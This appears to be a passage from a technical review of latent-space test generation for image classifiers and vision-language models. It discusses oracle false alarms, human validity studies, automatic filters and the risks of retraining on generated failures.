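Another requirement is that the network should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. People examined 30 of the failures, and all of them showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learned the distance properly. They removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and it was also a false alarm.

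The paper reports false-positive rates below 11.5%, but it calculates them as a share of all tests rather than of failures. The rate for the green-light requirement was 11.3%, even though every failure examined was false. A developer investigating failures needs to know what share of them are false.

Four further requirements covered ImageNet animals, and three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of those tests. About 36% of the insect failures were common to all three classifiers, which often answered "daisy" or "cardoon". One such picture shows a moth on a daisy. The flower is in the picture too, so this is arguably a weakness of giving each image a single label. One classifier also tended to mistake insects for ticks, which looks more like a real fault.

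### What the generator cannot draw

A VAE trained on the same data as the network under test has the same gaps. Large text-to-image models are trained on far more data, so a combination of features that is rare in the network's training data may be common in the generator's. For example, with automatically chosen training images, fine-tuning made Flux's faces only 1.3% more realistic on average, by a measure similar to FID, because Flux could already generate faces. The improvement was 75% for digits and driving scenes.

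Before fine-tuning, Flux's driving scenes differed from the training images. Some showed cars driving in the opposite direction to the car with the camera, and the camera's vertical perspective shifted. The prompts described the scene correctly, but the model had not learned what this camera's images look like. Fine-tuning removes such differences only if there are examples to learn from. The driving dataset has 10,885 images, so a combination that occurs in 1% of them has about 109 examples. The method therefore works for rare combinations but can't be relied on for those missing from the dataset.

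A generator that cannot draw a rare scene may leave out the rare feature and draw a common scene instead. The network will then probably pass the test, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it handles the rare case. This error is harder to notice than a false alarm. Mozumder and colleagues looked at random samples of the generated images, but they estimated the share of false results by hand only for failing tests. A similar estimate for passing tests would show how often a missing feature lets the network pass.

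The time needed for fine-tuning limits how many combinations a tester can try. The face dataset has 40 labelled features, which form 780 pairs. Fine-tuning one model takes 77 minutes, so doing it for every pair would take about 42 days on one GPU. The researchers tried a single model for several requirements, but its images matched the conditions less often.

### Using generated images to find real ones

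*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) avoids many of these problems by using generated images only as search queries. It looks for cases in which vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, report an object that is not there.

For each object, a language model first writes 50 prompts for scenes that might mislead the model under test without showing the object. DASH then adjusts the embedding $C$ of each prompt to minimise

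$$-\log p_{vlm}(\text{Yes} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\left(1 - p_{det}(q(C))\right)$$

Here $q(C)$ is the generated image, $p_{vlm}$ is the probability that the model under test answers "Yes, the object is present", and $p_{det}$ is the confidence of a separate object detector. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and the detector's confidence is 0.05, the loss is 0.16. If the generator draws the object, the values might be 0.99 and 0.95, which raises the loss to 3.01. The second term thus keeps the search from succeeding by drawing the object. DASH uses a diffusion model that needs only one denoising step, so calculating the gradient takes much less computation.

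DASH then uses the generated image to retrieve 20 similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. It keeps those for which the model outputs "Yes" and the detector finds no object. For each picture it keeps, it retrieves 50 more and repeats the check, then groups similar failures.

Across 380 objects and three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. Of the 3,800 images they checked by eye, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear. The rest were mistakes on real pictures, so neither the decoder nor an unrealistic combination of features can explain them.

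The experiment also compares searching an embedding with describing scenes in words. A simpler version of DASH used the same 50 prompts directly as text queries. For PaliGemma, one of the three models, the text queries found 1,892 groups of failures, while the version that adjusts the embeddings found 3,895. For the other two models, the embedding search found 28% and 61% more groups than the text queries. For "dam", the text queries led to waterfalls and other water, while the embedding search also led to cartoon frogs and a park bench, which would be hard to guess.

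Part of this advantage may come from searching with an image rather than a sentence. Searching with images generated from the unadjusted prompts would separate this effect from that of adjusting the prompts.

The failures depend strongly on the model. Of the images that fooled one of the three original models, an average of 60% also fooled the most vulnerable of the other models tested, but only 11% fooled Llama 3.2. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. DASH searches for failures that recur across groups of similar images, so it misses scenes with only one or two examples on the web. This makes it better at finding overlooked weaknesses than truly rare ones.

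### Text and language models

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues searched the latent space of a sentence generator to find translation errors. Some recent tools for testing language systems change the words directly. *EMBERS* (2026) tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write an answer to a question. It starts with questions that the system answers correctly and repeatedly alters them in ways based on known defects, using web searches to help keep the altered questions faithful. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. The question-generating model adapts its questions to the answers, so feedback guides the search much as in SINVAD, but without a latent space.

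The approach is harder to apply to text than to images. A small step in a latent space can make a digit slightly thicker, but a sentence changes by whole words, and one word such as "not" can reverse the right answer. The oracle is also harder to define. *EMBERS* points out that a classifier's failure appears as a change of class, while a research system writes open-ended answers, for which no such change is easy to define. Weissl and colleagues limit their claims to images and expect that language, audio or code would need different generators, controls and validity rules.

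## Are the failures real, and does retraining on them help?

Researchers usually score a test generator by the number of failures it finds within a fixed budget, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* notes. An automatic oracle normally identifies the failures, so a tool can raise its score by producing images that the oracle wrongly counts as failures. These false failures distort comparisons between tools. They are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to train a network on the failures, because the network would learn mistakes from them.

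### How a reported failure can be false

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 5, and a search in the latent space narrows the gap at the lower left until the network under test outputs 6. If people still see a 5, the network has made a mistake. But the image may have become a smudge that nobody would call a digit. The gap may have closed completely, so that the image is a 6 and the network is right. Or the gap may be so small that people can't agree on the digit.

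The oracle can also be wrong about a valid image. For example, a differential oracle can report a failure when only the second network is wrong. The table shows what the prediction-flip and differential oracles report in these cases for a seed that the network under test correctly classified as a 5.

| What people see | Network under test | Second network | Prediction-flip oracle | Differential oracle | Did the network under test err? |
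|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 5 | 6 | 5 | failure | failure | yes |
| Clear 5 | 6 | 6 | failure | nothing | yes |
| Clear 5 | 5 | 6 | nothing | failure | no |
| Clear 6 | 6 | 6 | failure | nothing | no |
| Clear 6 | 5 | 5 | nothing | nothing | yes |
| Between 5 and 6 | 6 | 5 | failure | failure | no right answer |
| Smudge | 6 | 5 | failure | failure | no right answer |

When a generated input belongs to a different class from the original, the prediction-flip oracle can raise a false alarm (fourth row) or miss a mistake (fifth row). The differential oracle avoids the false alarm in the fourth row but also misses the mistake in the fifth.

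Duan and colleagues reply that flips are signs of instability, and that a network is too sensitive if its prediction changes when the image has barely changed in meaning. That is a fair criticism if the image is still a 5, but if it has become a 6, the prediction should change. The reply therefore depends on images usually keeping their class when LATTE moves them towards another one, and Duan and colleagues did not have people check this.

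### What people see in the images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, DeepJanus moves the outline of a digit, SINVAD changes the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes values in the early layers of a generator. Each tool produced 100 failures from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a house-number dataset, always starting from a 5. Two of 220 crowdworkers looked at each image and either chose a digit or said that it showed none.

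The table gives the share of images that people found valid and the share of valid images that still showed a 5.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: still a 5 | SVHN: valid | SVHN: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

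On MNIST, the two tools that use generative models almost always produced a recognisable digit, but more than 40% of the time the digit was no longer a 5. This is probably because a decoder trained on digits tends to produce digits, and moving far enough through its latent space leads to a different one.

The SVHN percentages make the results look better than they are, because Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. For SINVAD, that removed 26 of the 100 images. Both assessors saw a digit in 67 of the 100, and 9% of 67 is about six, so only about six of the 100 reported failures are confirmed mistakes.

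These rates may not apply to other digits, since a small change can turn a 5 into a 3 or a 6. House-number photographs also often include part of a neighbouring digit, so some people may have named the wrong one. But four of the five tools preserved labels poorly on SVHN, and most evaluations of test generators assume that labels are preserved.

False alarms should also become more common as networks improve. Let $c$ be the share of generated images whose class has changed and $e$ the network's error rate on the others. If the network classifies every changed image correctly, the share of flips that are real mistakes is

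$$\frac{(1-c)\,e}{(1-c)\,e + c}$$

With $c$ = 5%, this share is 66% for a network that errs on 10% of the unchanged images but only 16% for one that errs on 1%, even though the generator is equally good in both cases. This is consistent with earlier work that Riccio and Tonella cite of their own, in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the tested network was of high quality.

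### Mimicry's study and SINVAD's

Weißl and colleagues showed people images from Mimicry, SINVAD and DeepJanus, ten per tool for each dataset. Participants ticked every class they recognised or chose "not applicable". The researchers recruited 30 people per dataset and kept about 20 after discarding those who failed an attention check. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answers that named any class, and the second is the share that named the original one.

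| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97%, 46% | 79%, 36% | 83%, 69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94%, 42% | 76%, 27% | 82%, 27% |
| SVHN | 87%, 24% | 67%, 13% | 79%, 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, 47% | 59%, 26% | not applicable |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 71%, 19% | 71%, 24% | not applicable |

Mimicry had the highest validity on the first four datasets and tied with SINVAD on ImageNet. Its images kept their original class less than half the time on every dataset, and DeepJanus's kept theirs more often on both digit datasets. But Mimicry searches for images on the boundary between two classes, so some loss of the original class is intended. On MNIST, another 42% of answers named the class on the other side of the boundary. An image that people see as either a 5 or a 6 is a good boundary test but not evidence of an error.

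The ImageNet result is harder to interpret. People named some class for 71% of Mimicry's images but the original or target class for only 25%, so they named a different class for nearly half the images. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, and many people could not tell an electric ray from a stingray even in a good photograph. Weißl and colleagues do not report how often participants identified real photographs correctly, so it is unclear how much of the problem lies with the generated images.

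The sample is also small. Having 20 people judge each image makes the verdict on it more reliable, but ten images are too few to show much about the thousands a tool can produce.

*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* describes a larger study by SINVAD's developers. They made three altered versions of each of 100 real images, one with SINVAD and two with pixel-based attacks. About 300 people rated handwritten digits, and about 300 rated handwritten letters. Each person rated 33 images from 1 to 5 on how much they resembled the original class and the rival class. Each altered image received about 30 ratings.

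The researchers calculated a confusion score by subtracting the difference between the two ratings from 5. If a person rates an image 5 for looking like the digit 5 and 1 for looking like the digit 6, the score is 1. If both ratings are 3, the score is 5. SINVAD's images had the highest scores on both datasets, but the difference from the next most confusing method was only small to medium.

Static would also get a high confusion score, because people would give it 1 point for both classes. To rule out static, the researchers added the two ratings. A clear 5 or an even mixture of two classes should total about 6, but static only 2. SINVAD's digits averaged 6.12 and real ones 6.24, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that most of SINVAD's images look like characters.

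The researchers treat the confusion as a sign that SINVAD searches a space that matches human perception. That seems right, but the confusion also weakens the case that the images reveal faults.

### How well do automatic checks agree with people?

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. One is to train a VAE on the same data as the network under test and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. Riccio and Tonella tried two such filters. Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) sets its threshold by comparing ordinary images with an unrelated dataset, such as clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors of the training images, so it needs no second dataset, and sets the threshold to reject only one ordinary image in 10,000.

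Riccio and Tonella report that the filters agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. Most of the images were valid, so a rule that accepted every image would also have agreed with people often. The table compares the filters with that rule, using the paper's published counts and averaging over the tools.

| Dataset | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle | Invalid images DAIV rejected | Invalid images SelfOracle rejected |
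|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 67% | 83% | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SVHN | 81% | 70% | 76% | 40 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| ImageNet (pizza) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Neither filter did better than accepting every image. All of SelfOracle's correct rejections and 30 of DAIV's were house-number images from DeepJanus, but the filters rejected nearly all the images from that tool, including 46 that people considered valid. People judged 26 images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations invalid across the three datasets, and both filters accepted all 26.

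This is probably because a VAE filter detects images that differ statistically from the training data, while a generative model produces images that resemble those data. The filter and the generator can share a weakness, particularly if the generator is also a VAE. The filters also rejected many valid digits from the pixel-based tools because their backgrounds were not completely black. A VAE filter cannot detect that an image's class has changed, since a well-drawn 6 is as easy to reconstruct as a well-drawn 5.

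Later tools still use these filters. *XMutant* (2025) checks images with SelfOracle, citing its high agreement with people, but also has human assessors judge both validity and label. For film reviews, it asks ChatGPT five times whether an altered text is positive, negative or invalid. Unlike an image filter, this checks the label as well as validity.

A simple similarity threshold is no safer, because one that works well for clothing can let many bad digits through. Merabishvili and colleagues required generated images to score at least 0.95 on structural similarity to the seed, limited the pixel distance, and discarded images for which the network's confidence was too low. Two reviewers then judged the images without knowing which method had produced them. Across all eight settings combined, they accepted 62% of the MNIST images, 97% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 60% of the CIFAR-10 images.

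A generated test image may be invalid because its seed was already invalid. Merabishvili and colleagues show a generated digit that people rejected even though the network classified it as the requested digit. When truncation moved it towards the average image, people accepted it, but the network changed its prediction. An image can be almost identical to its seed and still be invalid if nobody has checked the seed.

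*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version, including structural similarity, a VAE's reconstruction error and the distance between features from pretrained networks. A simple classifier learns from human labels which combinations of these measures indicate a valid image. It labels the pairs it is confident about, a person labels a few of the rest, and the classifier is retrained. This repeats until every pair is labelled.

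This method reached an average accuracy of 97% on two datasets. One came from a company that inspects power grids and wanted to simulate foreign weather, for example by adding Canadian snow to photographs taken in South Korea. Without human labelling, the 13 measures together were 15 percentage points more accurate than the VAE's reconstruction error alone, and 4.6 points more accurate than a measure called visual information fidelity. The rounds of labelling added 7.5 points.

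These are the best results among the automatic checks, but they come from altered photographs, not images generated from a latent space. Snow can hide an electricity pylon but is unlikely to make it look like something else. If a search can turn a 5 into a 6, the human labels would have to record whether the digit is still a 5 as well as whether the image is acceptable. Ghobari and colleagues also point out that suitable thresholds vary considerably between datasets, so a tester can't simply reuse a classifier trained on power-grid photographs.

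### Distance in a pretrained encoder

Duan and colleagues did not compare their DINOv2 distances between tests and seeds with human judgements of the same images. The human study by Weißl and colleagues allows a rough check, since both studies covered SINVAD and Mimicry.

| Dataset | DINOv2 distance: SINVAD | DINOv2 distance: Mimicry | People saw the original class: SINVAD | People saw the original class: Mimicry |
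|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 36% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 26% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 24% | 19% |

SINVAD's images had smaller DINOv2 distances to their seeds than Mimicry's on all three datasets, but people recognised the original class more often in Mimicry's images on two of them. A smaller distance is therefore not enough to conclude that more images kept their original label. This doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because the studies used different seeds, networks and search settings, and the ImageNet experiments covered different classes.

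SINVAD's tendency to blur photographs could explain the difference, because a blurred image keeps the layout and colour of its seed but loses the details people need to recognise the object. With digits, the more likely problem is that a small edit can change the class, while thickening every stroke changes far more of the image but leaves the digit the same. Any measure of overall similarity will be unreliable here unless it gives extra weight to the features that distinguish the classes.

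### Does a better generator solve the problem?

The StyleGANs that Weißl and colleagues trained for Mimicry had far better (lower) Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs) than the VAEs that Dola and colleagues chose for CIT4DNN:

| Dataset | VAE in CIT4DNN | StyleGAN in Mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92 | 2.34 |
| SVHN | 62 | 4.20 |

The other two VAEs in CIT4DNN scored 43 on runway images and 120 on driving scenes. Dola and colleagues warn that FID varies greatly between implementations and depends on the number of images compared. They compared scores only within their own experiments, between their VAEs and between ways of choosing tests from the same VAE. FID also relies on a network trained on photographs, which may be poorly suited to assessing handwriting. The scores therefore don't show that Mimicry's digits are 47 times as realistic as CIT4DNN's. The gap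 is so large on all three datasets that the StyleGANs' images are probably more realistic, but a fair comparison would run the same FID code on equal numbers of images from both kinds of model.

A better generator doesn't guarantee that more of the failures are real, because FID measures the quality of ordinary samples. The search selects unusual images that change the network's prediction, and flaws in the generator can cause such a change. Mimicry's StyleGAN for SVHN had an FID of 4.20, yet people saw the original digit in only 24% of answers.

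Riccio and Tonella's pizza experiment provides more direct evidence that the search affects validity. They ran SINVAD and Feature Perturbations with the same generator, BigGAN, and each tool produced 20 images. The two assessors agreed on only ten of SINVAD's images, six of which they judged valid, but they agreed that all 20 from Feature Perturbations were valid. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, whereas SINVAD has no such limit.

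Such a limit is a sensible safeguard for ordinary testing but is harder to use for rare inputs, because it could remove the rare tests along with the false failures. Dola and colleagues measured realism only in the central 99% of the latent space, so their FID scores do not show where the limit should be.

### Does retraining on the failures help?

The published evaluations of SINVAD, CIT4DNN, Mimicry, LATTE and the truncation method do not report retraining a network on the generated tests, so they provide no evidence that retraining on such failures helps, either on new generated tests or on real data. Developers often hope to repair a network by adding its failures to the training data, and the SINVAD paper suggests further training as one possible response to the weak spots the method finds.

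In an earlier experiment, Fijalkow and Gupta found that training a classifier on rotated, sheared and shifted digits reduced its errors on GAN images of such digits, without an obvious loss of accuracy on real test images. But the training images were altered real digits with known labels, and the researchers had not selected them for causing a network to fail.

Results with pixel-based tests are less encouraging. Yang, Shi and colleagues saw no steady improvement from retraining, and retraining on one kind of attack did not fix the failures another tool had found. If latent-space tests behave the same way, a network could learn to pass new tests from one generator and remain weak on other inputs.

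The human studies suggest that retraining could also teach the network wrong labels. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 SINVAD failures that started from photographs of a 5 and adds them all to the training data as 5s. At the rates Riccio and Tonella found for SVHN, about 100 would show no digit, 80 would show a 5, and the other 820 would show a different digit that the network would be trained to call a 5. Even on MNIST, more than 400 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong.

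In the label-mixing experiment with SINVAD, the more wrong labels the training data contained, the more easily the network confused the two classes. Retraining on unchecked failures could therefore create the same kind of fault that the tests are supposed to find.

People could correct the labels before training. An image that has become a 6 is a good training example if it is labeled 6, although it may add little if the network already classifies it correctly. An ambiguous image could have a split label, such as 60% for 5 and 40% for 6, which would teach the network to be uncertain about it. With the differential oracle, this manual step is unavoidable, because a disagreement between two networks does not supply a label.

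Even if the labels are correct, the network could learn to recognise the generator. If a developer adds thousands of generated 5s but no other generated digits, the network could learn to label any image with faint traces of the decoder as a 5. It would then do very well on new generated 5s without getting any better at recognising real ones. Including all the digits would reduce this risk, as would testing the retrained network on images from a generator of a different design.

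An ordinary test set can show whether retraining has done damage, but it contains too few rare inputs to show much benefit on them. Only about one of MNIST's 10,000 test images should fall in the rarest zone, so a developer could halve the error rate on rare digits and see no change in the accuracy score.
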